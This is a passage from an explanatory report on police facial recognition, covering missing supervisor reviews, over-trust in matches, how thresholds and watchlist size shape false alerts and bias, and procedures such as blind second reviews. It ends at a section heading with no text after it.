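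Staff in the department's Intelligence Division marked about 33% of their searches in 2024 and 2025 as not reviewed by a supervisor. That figure does not cover the department's main face-search unit, the Facial Identification Section, which ran about 26,000 analyses in 2025, so it cannot be used to estimate how many of those analyses lacked review.

The 33% is also hard to interpret. Investigators found the department's written rules ambiguous, so some staff may not have known that they needed approval. A supervisor may also have looked at a match without anyone recording it. Some police units likewise failed to document the second examiner's review, so an auditor can't tell whether it took place.

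Some problems arise before the comparison starts. The department's software includes a paintbrush tool and lets staff export a picture to edit elsewhere, which the department's current policy doesn't permit. Officials acknowledged that some former investigators had edited images extensively but said current staff do not. If an examiner alters a blurred face until the software returns a good match, a supervisor who sees only the edited picture may approve a likeness the examiner created. The city now requires the police to keep both the original and edited pictures.

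Staff also used three search products, each with its own algorithm and collection of photographs. The units kept separate records, so two of them could search for the same face without knowing it and get different names. The conflict ought to warn investigators, but they can notice it only if they see both results. The department says it has since moved the Intelligence Division's requests into a central system.

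New York police normally compare a suspect's picture with arrest and parole photographs, according to the NYPD's *Facial Recognition* (2026). The Legal Aid Society's *NYPD POST Act Violations* (2025), the complaint that led to the audit, quotes an earlier policy under which a search of any other collection needed a senior officer's approval, for a specific case and a stated reason. The logs contain 98 approved requests over two years, all sent to Customs and Border Protection, with no refusals and little explanation for the approvals. Senior officers may have approved everything, staff may have sent them only strong requests, or nobody may have logged the refusals. The audit established that the approvals did not follow the policy, but not that the searches produced wrong matches.

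### The British inspection

British inspectors were more concerned with what happens after a match. *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, a statement from HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, reports that some less experienced investigators didn't understand that they had to corroborate a possible match. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* reports that inspectors found a small number of cases in which officers relied too heavily on the technology and took inappropriate action. These cases are direct evidence of over-trust in real investigations, though "a small number" is too vague to give a rate.

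Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* reports that less experienced investigators are more likely to request searches, so the most frequent users of the results may also have the weakest understanding of them. The Home Office surveyed 779 people who use the national police database, about 13% of those eligible. Nearly two-thirds could not recall any training in face matching in the past year. A match does not meet the legal standard for evidence of identity, but about a third of officers thought it did or were unsure.

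Big Brother Watch says that some officers treated the system's "probability scoring" as entirely accurate. The criticism is fair, but its wording repeats part of the misunderstanding, because a similarity score is not a probability.

Police ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% of them, about 216,000, returned at least one possible match for somebody to check, according to CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), which credits the inspectors. CaraComp sells face-comparison software. Biometric Update puts the total number of searches at more than 300,000 a year. The 74% figure doesn't measure how many of the possible matches were the right person.

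Forces are supposed to audit 1% of their search records. LBC reports that two audited the correct number and ten audited more. Seven had no auditor, two had auditors who couldn't open the database, and 22 sent in incomplete figures or none. Of the 43 forces in England and Wales, 12 therefore did at least what the rules required, and 31 either did not or couldn't show that they had.

Even a complete audit might miss failures to corroborate matches. Several forces make fewer than 1,000 searches a year, so they need to audit no more than about ten searches. If officers failed to corroborate one match in 50, an audit of ten would miss every case 82% of the time.

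The inspectors also examined how police chiefs responded to evidence of bias. In 2024, the National Physical Laboratory found that the national database's algorithm returned more false matches for some demographic groups at the threshold then in use. Police raised the threshold, which reduced both false and correct matches, then lowered it again in November 2024 after forces complained. Inspectors could not be certain whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrest. Forces keep poor records of how they use the results, so this uncertainty isn't evidence that the bias did no harm.

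At London's Metropolitan Police, staff search the national database only if the force's own system finds no match, according to Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition*. This saves work when the first search succeeds, but if the culprit is in neither database, the second search gives the examiner another set of lookalikes. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data regulator, criticised the force for documenting the process poorly but rated its safeguards "reasonable" overall.

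### What police gain, and why nobody knows the error rate

Police report that the main benefit is speed. South Wales Police took about fourteen days to identify someone from an image without face searches, and typically takes minutes with them, according to the Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023). The same force used images from a bus and other cameras to arrest Craig Walters within 48 hours of an attack on a woman, and a court jailed him for life in 2021. The inspectors agree that the technology can be valuable, and add that it has reduced the need to publish suspects' pictures in the media, which protects people who turn out to be innocent.

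These gains are substantial, but a faster identification can still be wrong. The inspectors found that forces generally couldn't show that face searches had improved their performance, because they hadn't collected the right information. The searches may still help, but a force that can point to a successful case can't estimate how many others there were, or how often a wrong match misdirected an investigation.

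Essex Police reported one false match in 383,000 live scans, according to Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations*. This rate is per face scanned, so it doesn't apply to an examiner who must choose from a list of lookalikes.

An error rate can't be calculated from the known wrongful arrests either. Detroit police made 100 searches in 2023, and one led to Woodruff's arrest, which is 1% of searches. But many searches produce no lead. In 2025, only one of the department's nine searches produced a lead. If the same share applied in 2023, the 100 searches would have produced about 11 leads, and one wrongful arrest would be about 9% of those.

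In New York, the Legal Aid Society says it has seen seven wrongful arrests involving face searches in five years. If police made 26,000 searches in each of those years, that would be one wrongful arrest per 18,600 searches, a rate nearly 190 times lower than Detroit's. These figures are too weak to show that New York's examiners are 190 times better, because the seven cases are only those that one legal organisation came across, and the Detroit rate is based on a single arrest.

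Wrongful arrests are also easy to miss. A defendant has to learn that police used a face search and then show that he is the wrong man. A defendant with a weak alibi may plead guilty, and one whose file doesn't mention the search can't challenge it. The count leaves out the human check's successes too. When an examiner rejects a lookalike, or a detective clears a suspect with a phone call, there is no arrest for a newspaper to report.

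### Correct alerts that people dismissed

Wrongly dismissing a correct alert leaves even less evidence than a wrongful arrest, because the wanted person is unlikely to complain, whereas someone wrongly arrested can sue. Nobody knows whether any of the 16 alerts that officers in the London trials did not act on were correct. Target's missed alarm came to light only because the theft was too obvious to miss. To discover that they had wrongly rejected a face alert, police would usually have to catch the person later and then search their old logs.

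Public records of failure give a lopsided view of operators because they contain the matches that people accepted too readily but very few of those they rejected too readily. An agency that learned only from lawsuits would conclude that its staff trust the system too much, even if they also dismissed half of the correct alerts.

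## How can the number of alerts be cut, and at what cost?

An agency can cut alerts by raising the threshold, shortening the watchlist, or changing what the software does with a match before an operator sees it. Each method gives operators more time for the remaining alerts but may also remove correct ones. These losses are hard to notice because operators never see the missing alerts.

### Stricter thresholds for live cameras

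Raising the threshold removes many false alerts at first and fewer with each further increase, while the system misses more and more wanted people. The rate of one false alert per 5,700 people comes from the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026). The laboratory replayed video from five police deployments in London and Cardiff in 2022, in which 401 volunteers walked past the cameras among the crowd, most about ten times. It used a list of 180,000 faces, much longer than any police list, and divided the resulting false alert rate by ten to estimate the rate for a list of 18,000.

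The table applies those estimates to the station with 50,000 passers-by, 20 of them on the watchlist.

| Threshold | False alerts in the test | Listed people recognised | False alerts at the station | Listed people missed at the station | False alerts avoided per extra person missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 48 | 93.8% | 60 | 1.2 | – |
| 50 | 21 | 91.7% | 26 | 1.7 | about 80 |
| 55 | 7 | 89.3% | 9 | 2.1 | 36 |
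| 60 | 2 | 86.7% | 2.5 | 2.7 | 12 |
| 63 | 0 | 83.1% | under 2.5 | 3.4 | under 4 |

The last column compares each threshold with the one above it in the table. If each check takes two minutes, raising the threshold from 45 to 50 saves more than two and a half hours of work for each extra person missed, but raising it from 55 to 60 saves only 24 minutes. A force also has to count the innocent people whom officers stop when an operator accepts a false alert.

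The figures in the lower rows are rough because they are based on few errors. Three people caused all seven false alerts at a threshold of 55. The volunteers had recent watchlist photographs and were told not to look down at their phones, so a system in real use would probably miss more people at every threshold.

A loose threshold affects some groups more than others. At a threshold of 50 with the full list, Black women triggered false alerts on 2.67% of their walks past the camera, compared with 0.52% for all volunteers. The laboratory judged the algorithm inequitable at that threshold with a list of 18,000.

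Some forces have few false alerts left to remove. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 live alerts in 2024–25 were true at a threshold of 0.6, which is on a different algorithm's scale. A stricter setting could have removed at most ten false alerts and would probably have removed some true ones too. ID Tech Wire reports that an earlier laboratory test of that algorithm produced one false match at 0.62 and none at 0.64. Police may choose a figure below the Home Office's 0.64, according to Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*.

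Better pictures can make up for some of the matches lost to a strict threshold. At a threshold of 55, recognition ranged from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% on a day at Piccadilly Circus. That gap is wider than the one between thresholds of 45 and 60, partly because different volunteers attended on different days. OSAC also cites a test in which a screen that drew people's gaze towards the camera reduced the share of listed people the system missed.

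### How many errors get past the reviewer?

A stricter threshold leaves fewer false matches, but those that remain are harder for people to spot. In a test by Edakoth and colleagues, reviewers accepted about 8.5%, 10% and 21% of false matches in three ranges of similarity score, from lowest to highest. We can use these rates to estimate how many false matches would get past both the algorithm and the reviewer.

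Take a million comparisons between different people. At a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, the algorithm wrongly matches 1,000 of them. A threshold of 1 in 10,000 would have let through only 100 of those, one of 1 in 100,000 only ten, and one of 1 in a million only one. The 1,000 false matches therefore divide into 900 in the lowest range, 90 in the middle, nine in the highest and one beyond it. If reviewers treat that last one like the others in the highest range, the number they accept is

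(900 × 0.085) + (90 × 0.10) + (10 × 0.21) ≈ 88

At stricter thresholds the lower ranges drop out of the sum.

| False match rate of the threshold | False matches to review | Wrongly accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | about 88 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 11 or 12 | 11–12% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 2 or 3 | 21–29% |

The higher figures assume that reviewers always accept the one match beyond the highest range. Moving from the loosest threshold to the strictest cuts the false matches reviewers see by 99% and the false matches they accept by about 97%, even though they accept a larger share of those they see. A reviewer who accepted every match at the strictest threshold would let through only ten errors, compared with 88 for a careful reviewer at the loosest.

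The calculation assumes that a typical false match is as convincing as the pairs chosen for the experiment, which probably makes the acceptance rates too high. It also assumes that operators with poor pictures and an alert on the screen do as well as the volunteers, which may make the rates too low.

Live systems also operate at lower false match rates than the experiment tested. The rates in the table are per comparison, and the station's system makes 18,000 comparisons for each passer-by. One false alert per 5,700 people is therefore about one per 100 million comparisons, a hundredth of the lowest rate that Edakoth and colleagues used. They expect reviewers to do worse on the false matches that occur at such a low rate, but they had too few photographs to find any.

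How many true matches are missed depends on the pictures. With the passport-style photographs, the algorithms missed at most ten in 1,000 at any of these settings. With the street video, raising the threshold from 45 to 63 made them miss another 107 in 1,000. Operators also miss some. Ana, from the earlier example, rejects 16% of true matches, so she would dismiss about 150 of the 938 that the system finds at 45, which is more than the 107 lost by raising the threshold.

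### Stricter thresholds for stored images

Searches of stored photographs involve a similar trade-off. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the algorithm behind the UK's Police National Database on about 180,000 faces, using 3,513 searches for people in the collection and 3,914 for people who were not.

| Threshold | Searches that found the right person | Searches for absent people that returned somebody |
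|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% |

On these figures, a threshold of 0.85 removes nearly all the false results with a loss of only about 2%. But Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that when police briefly raised the real database's threshold in 2024, the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%.

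At about 25,000 searches a month, the change would have reduced the number of searches with results to check from 14,000 to 3,500. Whether this would have been worthwhile depends on how many of the 10,500 lost results were correct, which the published figures don't show. The laboratory's searches used clear photographs, including selfies, while police often have only a still from a shop's camera. A correct match to a blurred still may score well below 0.85, so police could lose many more correct matches than the table suggests.

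The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory test reports that the algorithm returns the right person in over 99% of searches for people in the database at the setting police use. In the table, this corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower. Officials would not tell Wilding and Boffey the actual threshold. At 0.80, 9.9% of searches for Black women who were not in the database returned somebody, compared with 0.1% for White women, so the extra work and suspicion would fall mostly on some groups.

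An agency could instead shorten the candidate list. With no threshold, the algorithm ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches and second in two more. With pictures this good, an examiner could stop after two faces and miss only one match. However, the real database holds 19 million images, so more lookalikes can rank near the top, and a poor picture may still need a longer list.

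### Smaller and fresher watchlists

Shortening a watchlist reduces false alerts without making the system worse at recognising the people who stay on it. The laboratory expects a list of 1,800 people to produce one false alert per 57,000 people scanned at threshold 55, a tenth of the rate for a list of 18,000. The College of Policing, citing operational experience, says that the length of the list affects the number of false alerts less than the size of the crowd does. In principle the two should matter equally, but the laboratory calculated its rates for shorter lists rather than measuring them, so a force should check how trimming its own list affects false alerts.

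The force's choice of names to remove matters more than the number it removes. If it cuts the list from 18,000 names to 1,800 at random, the station's false alerts fall from nine to about one, but the number of listed people who pass the camera also falls, from 20 to two. About 67% of alerts are still correct, and the force is looking for a tenth as many people. To raise that share, it has to remove people who are unlikely to pass the camera, such as those in prison or living at the other end of the country.

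Removing out-of-date entries cuts alerts without losing any useful ones. An accurate hot list would have prevented the 161 alerts that Los Angeles officers received about cars that were not stolen, and the officers would have recovered just as many stolen cars. Removing the entries takes clerical work, which often falls on another agency that gains little from it.

Keeping lists short can conflict with good recognition. OSAC advises agencies to consider storing several photographs of each person, because this helps the system recognise them. But by the laboratory's reasoning, doubling the number of photographs would also double the false alerts. An agency might therefore store extra photographs only of the people it most needs to find.

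A facial recognition trial in 25 New Zealand supermarkets shows that narrow watchlists can produce few alerts. According to the public broadcaster RNZ (2025), staff could not list anyone under 18 or thought to be vulnerable, and stores did not share their lists. The Privacy Commissioner's *Inquiry into Foodstuffs North Island trial use of facial recognition technology* (2025) reports 226 million face scans and 1,742 alerts over seven months, or about one alert per store every three days. Staff confirmed 1,208 of the alerts.

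If the stores had shared all 25 lists, and the lists were equally long and named different people, comparisons would have increased 25-fold, and false alerts probably would have too. The 534 unconfirmed alerts, if all were false, would have become about 13,000. But with separate lists, someone who had attacked staff in one supermarket could enter another without triggering an alert. The trial did not test shared lists, so we can't tell from it how many such people the stores missed.

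### Merging repeated alerts

When one person or car causes many alerts, merging them can save more work than any change to the threshold. Limiting alerts to one per plate would have cut the Los Angeles police cars' total by 88%. That would be too drastic, because a patrol would still need to know if a stolen car reappeared after three weeks. A better rule might keep one open alert for each car and update its location with each sighting.

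Suppressing repeat face alerts depends on software that follows each person through the zone of recognition, and OSAC warns buyers to confirm that a product can do this. If the software instead mutes the watchlist entry after an alert, a false match with a lookalike at 9:00 could suppress the alert when the wanted man walks past at 9:01.

Merging alerts can also leave an agency without the records it needs to choose a threshold. The system may log only the first score above the threshold, even though later frames of the same person might have scored much higher. OSAC points out that the agency then can't infer from its log how many alerts a stricter threshold would have removed. Logging the highest score as well would solve this.

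Repeat alerts on different days are harder to merge. A force can mute a commuter's watchlist entry for a week after officers have spoken to him, but it may then miss him breaking the conditions of his release. An innocent commuter who resembles someone on the list can also trigger repeated alerts. To stop them, the system would have to store his face and recognise him every day, which is the kind of tracking that deletion rules exist to prevent.

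### Urgency, likelihood and limits

Ranking alerts by urgency changes how long each one waits but doesn't reduce the work. Suppose one operator is busy 90% of the time with two-minute checks. If alerts form a single queue, the average wait is 18 minutes. If a tenth of them are urgent and go to the front, queueing theory gives an average wait of two minutes for the urgent ones and nearly 20 for the rest. If half are urgent, the waits become about three minutes and 33 minutes, so the benefit shrinks as staff label more alerts urgent. On a concourse, a person whose alert waits 20 minutes has gone by the time the operator checks it, so ranking an alert low there is much the same as not raising it.

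Agencies can also set a separate threshold for each watchlist, which OSAC says live systems should allow. Suppose the station's force puts the 180 most dangerous people on their own list at threshold 45 and the other 17,820 at 60. By the laboratory's reasoning, the short list would produce less than one false alert a day and the long one between two and three, for a total of about three, compared with nine when everyone is at 55. The system would also recognise 94% of the dangerous people instead of 89%, but recognition of the others would fall to 87%. Few other methods both reduce the workload and find more of the most dangerous people. However, Black women would still be the subject of a larger share of the false alerts at the loose threshold, although the number would be small.

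A graded alert tells the operator how likely it is to be correct. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested such alerts in *Likelihood Alarm Displays* (1988). Participants tracked a moving target while a simulated monitor warned them, by colour or synthetic speech, how likely it was that a set of numbers indicated a problem. The researchers found that these warnings could help people divide their attention between the tasks without necessarily adding to their load. In a laboratory experiment by Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), people trusted graded alarms more than ordinary on-off ones, and with graded alarms they did better on both the alarm task and a second task done at the same time.

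Neither experiment used faces, but the station figures show why grading could help with face alerts. At threshold 55, 67% of alerts are correct on average, but this rises to 87% for alerts that score above 60 and falls to 8% for those between 55 and 60. An operator with three alerts waiting would benefit from knowing which group each one belongs to. However, the operator may accept every alert with a high grade without comparing the faces. The grades also go out of date when the crowd or the watchlist changes.

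A limit on alerts per operator keeps the queue from growing, but the excess alerts must be dropped or sent to someone else. At the College of Policing's ceiling, the station produces about 68 alerts in five hours. A limit of 12 an hour would drop eight of them, and if these were chosen at random, about two would concern people on the watchlist. Dropping the lowest-scoring alerts would miss fewer of these people, but it would in effect raise the threshold whenever the station is busy, so a wanted person would be more likely to get through at rush hour. Sending the excess to a second operator avoids both problems but means paying another salary.

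### Lessons from refineries

The process industries, such as oil refining and chemicals, have set limits on alarms for decades. In the last 11 minutes before a 1994 explosion at a refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, the operators received 275 alarms. EEMUA 191, a guide from a British association of industrial equipment users, followed in 1999. It rates an average of less than one alarm per operator every ten minutes as very likely acceptable and more than one a minute as very likely unacceptable. ISA-18.2, a standard first published by the International Society of Automation in 2009, sets the most an operator can manage at about 12 alarms an hour and defines a flood as more than ten alarms in ten minutes.

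On this scale, recent face-matching deployments produce few alerts, three to eight per shift. Oakland's felony and custom-list alerts came to 13 an hour, which would be slightly too many for one person. All its alerts together came to about 125 an hour.

The target rates don't transfer directly, because they assume that operators can deal with an alarm fairly quickly. Six alerts an hour occupy 20% of an operator's time at two minutes each, but all of it at ten minutes each. An agency should therefore set its limit in minutes of work. Refinery engineers can also usually find out afterwards whether a tank was overfilling, while a police force may never learn whether an alert identified the right person.

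The rule that every alarm must be justified transfers better to automated identification systems. Under ISA-18.2, an alarm must require a timely response from the operator. Staff review each proposed alarm and record its likely cause, what the operator should do, how long there is to do it and what will happen if the operator doesn't act. A condition that requires no action from the operator may belong in a log, but it should not trigger an alarm.

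A police force could apply the same test to each watchlist entry or group of entries. If an alert is for a man wanted for assault, the operator should send officers within a minute or two. Oakland's stolen-plate alerts failed the test because the department had nobody to send. Switching them off was consistent with industrial practice, if somebody recorded and reviewed the reason. The standard requires similar controls for alarms that staff silence temporarily, because forgetting that an alarm is off may be worse than never having had it.

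### Software that filters alerts first

Companies now sell software that decides which alerts a person should see. icetana's *Reducing Operator Fatigue with AI Triage in SOC's* (2026) advertises a product for security control rooms that learns what is normal for each camera and lets customers write prompts describing what they want to find. The company does not say whether a language model interprets the prompts. The product handles video events such as fights and loitering vehicles, and the company makes no claims about face matches.

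icetana describes a shopping centre with 800 cameras where the product could reduce 180 alerts per 12-hour shift to about 22. This is an illustration, with no test data and no figure for real events that the software hides. The company's other numbers show why that figure matters. It says that 70% to 90% of alerts from traditional camera systems are false. If 80% of the 180 were false, 36 would be real, and a system that showed only 22 would hide at least 14 real events per shift. At 90%, only 18 would be real, and the system could show them all. A buyer can't tell from the reduction alone which of these has happened.

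An independent test would give the software a set of alerts with known answers and report how many real alerts it removed, as the National Physical Laboratory does when it tests thresholds. icetana offers no such result. Edakoth and colleagues suggest that language models could improve how a face-matching system shares information with its reviewer, but present this as a subject for research.

For faces, an agency could use a second algorithm as the filter and alert the operator only when both report a match. If their errors were independent, two algorithms that each wrongly matched one pair in 1,000 would both wrongly match the same pair only once in a million. Real algorithms share some mistakes. Edakoth and colleagues took the three most convincing false matches in the highest range from each of four algorithms. Those 12 choices included only nine different pairs, because three pairs were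 each matched by two algorithms. This overlap would almost never happen by chance among nearly nine million comparisons. A second algorithm would still remove many false alerts, but those left would be the ones most likely to fool a person too. It would also lose correct matches. If the first algorithm finds 89% of wanted people and the second confirms 95% of those, together they find 85%.

Somebody also has to check what the filter removed. A threshold makes this almost impossible, because the system deletes each face that scores below it. Triage software can keep the hidden alerts for a supervisor to sample, but the agency must then store more footage of people who did nothing wrong. If a supervisor checks 300 hidden alerts at random and finds no real event, up to 1% of hidden alerts could still be real. In icetana's example, 1% would be one or two missed events every shift. Lowering that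 limit to 0.1% would require about 3,000 checks, or 100 hours of work at two minutes each.

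## Which displays and procedures help operators decide better?

After an agency cuts its alerts to a number that staff can handle, it must still decide what each operator sees, in what order, and who checks the operator's decision. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* argues that agencies need detailed protocols for when and how staff may use matches, because having a person confirm them is not enough. Researchers have tested most possible measures only on volunteers. Working forensic examiners have taken part in some tests of ranked lists, second checks and pooled judgments, but often with fingerprints or bullets instead of faces.

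### A similarity score or a bare verdict

A similarity score, unlike a bare verdict, shows whether the algorithm is nearly certain or the pair has only just passed the threshold, so the operator can examine borderline pairs more closely. Mueller and colleagues advise agencies to show the score, because their volunteers leaned less towards "same" when they saw it. An earlier experiment by Carragher and Hancock found no extra benefit from adding a score to the verdict, but its participants could answer only "same" or "different", so it could not detect changes in their confidence.

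The scale used to display scores may also matter. Mueller and colleagues used an algorithm that gave scores from −0.1 to 1, with a threshold of 0.3. They stretched the scale so that the threshold became 0.5, which turned a raw score of 0.44 into 0.6. They thought this would be easier to understand but did not test it. An operator could easily misread 0.6 as a 60% chance of a match.

Scores can also change how alike two faces seem. In a second task in their experiment, Stewart and Kukucka showed 149 volunteers a robber's face beside three innocent lookalikes, each with a randomly assigned score. Of the 149, 110 wrongly picked one of the lookalikes.

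| Randomly assigned score | Average likeness rating, from 1 to 7 | Share of the 110 wrong picks |
|---|---|---|
| 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |

The scores changed the ratings but not the choices. Because the scores were random, any influence they had was bias. Real scores carry some information, as the graded alerts in the station example showed, so we can't conclude from this experiment that operators would do better without them. Mueller and colleagues' experiment has the opposite limitation, because their algorithm was never wrong.

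### Before or after the operator's own answer

Stewart and Kukucka suggest hiding the score, or revealing it only after the operator has recorded an answer. The operator could then change the answer, but the software would keep both versions. This is compatible with Mueller and colleagues' advice, because their volunteers also judged each pair before they saw the score. A score can therefore be more useful than a verdict alone even when it appears late. Neither experiment compared an early score with a late one.

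Hua and colleagues' volunteers recorded their own answers before seeing the system's, but still often dropped a right answer when the system contradicted it. Recording the first answer does, however, let a supervisor see the change.

Operators on a live desk know from the alert that the algorithm has found a match, so hiding the score hides only how strong the match is. The score also helps operators choose which of several waiting alerts to open. Software could sort the queue by score and hide the score during the comparison, though operators would soon learn that the first alert in the queue is usually the strongest.

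Some police forces show officers the similarity score and tell them to disregard it. In *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026) tested this with a copy of the Italian police's search system, which returns 50 candidates, each with a similarity percentage. Their 180 volunteers, in nine groups of 20, studied a face for five seconds and then looked for it in a list of 50. Each volunteer searched ten lists, five of which included the face. The table gives the share of lists they answered correctly.

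| Faces on the screen | No percentages | Percentages | Percentages, with an instruction to ignore them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six or eight (the paper gives both numbers) | 65% | 65% | 73% |
| Four | 63% | 51% | 55% |
| One | 65% | 58% | 48% |

Neither the percentages nor the instruction made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. The groups were small, and despite the gap between 73% and 48%, the effect of the instruction did not differ significantly between layouts. Volunteers who saw one face at a time and had to ignore the percentages did work harder, opening a side-by-side comparison about 47 times over the ten lists, compared with 27 for the others who saw one face at a time.

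Naser and colleagues argue that trying to ignore a score uses up attention. They add that volunteers who made more comparisons tended to do worse, but the correlation was weak (−0.18), and people who are unsure may compare more. In Fysh and Bindemann's study, labels swayed students even when they were trying to ignore them, which is better evidence against relying on an instruction to ignore the score. An agency that doesn't want the score to influence the comparison should hide it.

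### Shorter lists, shuffled lists and layout

The number of faces on the screen had a clearer effect than the percentages. Volunteers who saw six or eight at a time were right on 67% of lists on average, compared with 56% for those who saw four and 57% for those who saw one. When the right face was missing, they picked a wrong one on 28% of lists, compared with about 40% for the others.

These results conflict with Stewart and Kukucka's suggestion, borrowed from eyewitness research, to show candidates one at a time so that people don't just pick the closest match. Earlier face-matching experiments don't settle the matter. Naser and colleagues describe one in which people were right 82% of the time with ten faces together and 79% with a single face, and a later one in which they were right 66% of the time with ten and 84% with one. Guessing would be right half the time with a single face but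 only about 9% of the time with ten, which gives the single face an advantage in these comparisons.

Naser and colleagues' volunteers also had to remember the target face unless they clicked to see it again. An examiner can keep that face on the screen beside the candidates, which would probably help more than choosing whether to show four faces or eight.

The evidence for shorter lists is stronger because Heyer and colleagues found that both experienced reviewers and beginners did worse with longer lists. But how closely the lookalikes resemble the person being searched for can matter more than how many there are. White and colleagues' students did worse with eight passport photographs than Naser and colleagues' volunteers did with 50 faces.

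Shuffling the candidate list removes the influence of rank, which Dror and Wertheim found misled even the working fingerprint examiners they tested. Stewart and Kukucka report that some examiners now propose both shuffling the candidates and removing the scores.

Shuffling the list slows the search when the algorithm is good and examiners stop at the match. If the right person usually ranks first, an examiner who spends ten seconds on each face will usually find the match in ten seconds. Finding it takes over four minutes on average in a shuffled list of 50, and about 55 seconds in a shuffled list of ten. An agency could therefore let the algorithm choose ten faces and then shuffle them. Shuffling would not slow examiners who always read the whole list.

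### Faces first, records afterwards

In linear sequential unmasking, a forensic examiner studies the evidence from the crime scene and records what it shows before seeing anything about the suspect. A later version, which covers other kinds of decision, withholds irrelevant information and minimises, delays and documents relevant information that could bias the decision. This approach might also be used for face searches.

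| Step | What the examiner sees | What the examiner records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The picture from the camera | Whether it is good enough to use, and any visible marks |
| 2 | That picture beside the candidates, with no names or records | "Same", "different" or "can't tell" for each face, with a level of confidence |
| 3 | The scores and ranks | Any change of answer, and the reason |
| 4 | The linked records | Whether they support the match, and what to do next |

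Requiring examiners to judge a picture before they see any candidates could stop some searches, because a convincing lookalike can't sway that judgment. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the picture that led police to wrongly arrest Christopher Gatlin was grainy and showed a hooded, partly hidden face.

Stewart and Kukucka recommend sequential unmasking but did not test it. They found that people more often accused candidates who had been randomly assigned a criminal record. Sequential unmasking might help because examiners presumably can't be biased by a record they haven't seen. But an examiner who has answered "can't tell" may still change to "same" after reading about the convictions. The procedure would make that change visible but would not prevent it.

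The steps also take time, and officers need safety warnings immediately. A live team can divide the information instead. The operator in the van would see only the two faces and any details that help compare them, such as the date of the watchlist photograph, while the officers on the concourse would get the warning.

### What a second check is worth

A second reviewer helps only if they sometimes disagree with the first. Suppose again that two reviewers each wrongly accept 20% of false matches, and that each also wrongly rejects 20% of true ones. If they judge independently, requiring both to accept a match cuts the share of false matches accepted from 20% to 4%. But it also raises the share of true matches rejected from 20% to 36%, because both reviewers accept only 80% × 80% = 64% of them.

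| Procedure | False matches accepted | True matches rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20% | 20% |
| Both must accept; the second always repeats the first answer | 20% | 20% |
| Both must accept; the second repeats the first answer half the time | 12% | 28% |
| Both must accept; the two judge independently | 4% | 36% |
| Either may accept; the two judge independently | 36% | 4% |
| Two judge independently, and a third settles disagreements | 10% | 10% |

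At the station, the system correctly flags about 18 people and, at the College of Policing's ceiling, wrongly flags 50. One reviewer would accept about 14 of the correct alerts and ten of the false ones. If two independent reviewers had to agree, they would accept about 11 correct alerts and two false ones. The second check would prevent eight needless stops but miss three more wanted people, which may be acceptable if they are wanted for unpaid fines but not if they are suspected bombers.

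A third reviewer who settles disagreements reduces both kinds of error, and the first two would disagree on only 32% of alerts. This procedure may suit an office that compares stored photographs, but on a concourse the flagged person could be gone before the third reviewer answers.

Reviewers who never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes, because some lookalikes fool nearly everyone. Suppose three-quarters of false matches fool nobody and the rest fool 80% of reviewers. Each reviewer then accepts 20% of false matches overall. If two reviewers must agree to accept a match, they will accept 16% of false matches, compared with 4% if their errors were independent.

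*Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* measured how often working fingerprint examiners repeat each other's misses. Examiners missed 8.8% of true matches in an initial test. From other examiners' answers, the researchers estimated that an independent second examination would contradict 81% of these misses and repeat the other 19%. If the two examiners' errors were unrelated, the second would repeat only about 9%. The second check was still valuable, partly because a few weak examiners made many of the errors, so a colleague chosen at random was likely to be better.

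### Why the second reviewer should not know the first answer

A second reviewer who knows the first reviewer's answer tends to agree with it. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* describes a European study of firearms casework in which the odds of disagreement were five times higher when the second examiner did not know the first examiner's conclusion. For example, if informed examiners disagreed in 2% of cases, uninformed ones would disagree in about 9%. The effect was stronger when the first examiner had the higher professional status. This is the only study of the question in firearms work, but it used real cases and working examiners.

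The same paper describes an examiner who wrongly declared a match in a proficiency test. A qualified colleague who knew the examiner's conclusion had checked the comparison and agreed. The paper calls such a check "worse than ineffective" when it leads others to believe that two people reached the conclusion independently.

Knowing an earlier decision also seems to bias face recognition. In *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, people leaned towards an earlier decision they believed a super-recogniser had made. Those who scored well on a face recognition test were influenced too, so choosing talented reviewers does not remove the need to hide the first answer.

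An agency's procedure can reveal the first officer's judgment to the second, even when the system hides it. At UK ports, the immigration officer receives an image only if a police officer is satisfied with it, so the immigration officer can infer the police officer's judgment from the referral. To prevent this, the system could send every alert to both officers at the same time and release the result only when both have answered.

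At the station, a second reviewer who checked all 68 alerts would need over two hours at two minutes each. Checking only those that the first reviewer accepts would take less than 50 minutes. A quicker alternative to checking them all would be to mix some of the rejected alerts in with the accepted ones, so that the second reviewer can't tell which is which. If the two must work in sequence and the first reviewer's answer can't be hidden from the second, the junior reviewer should probably go first.

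### Averaging several judgments

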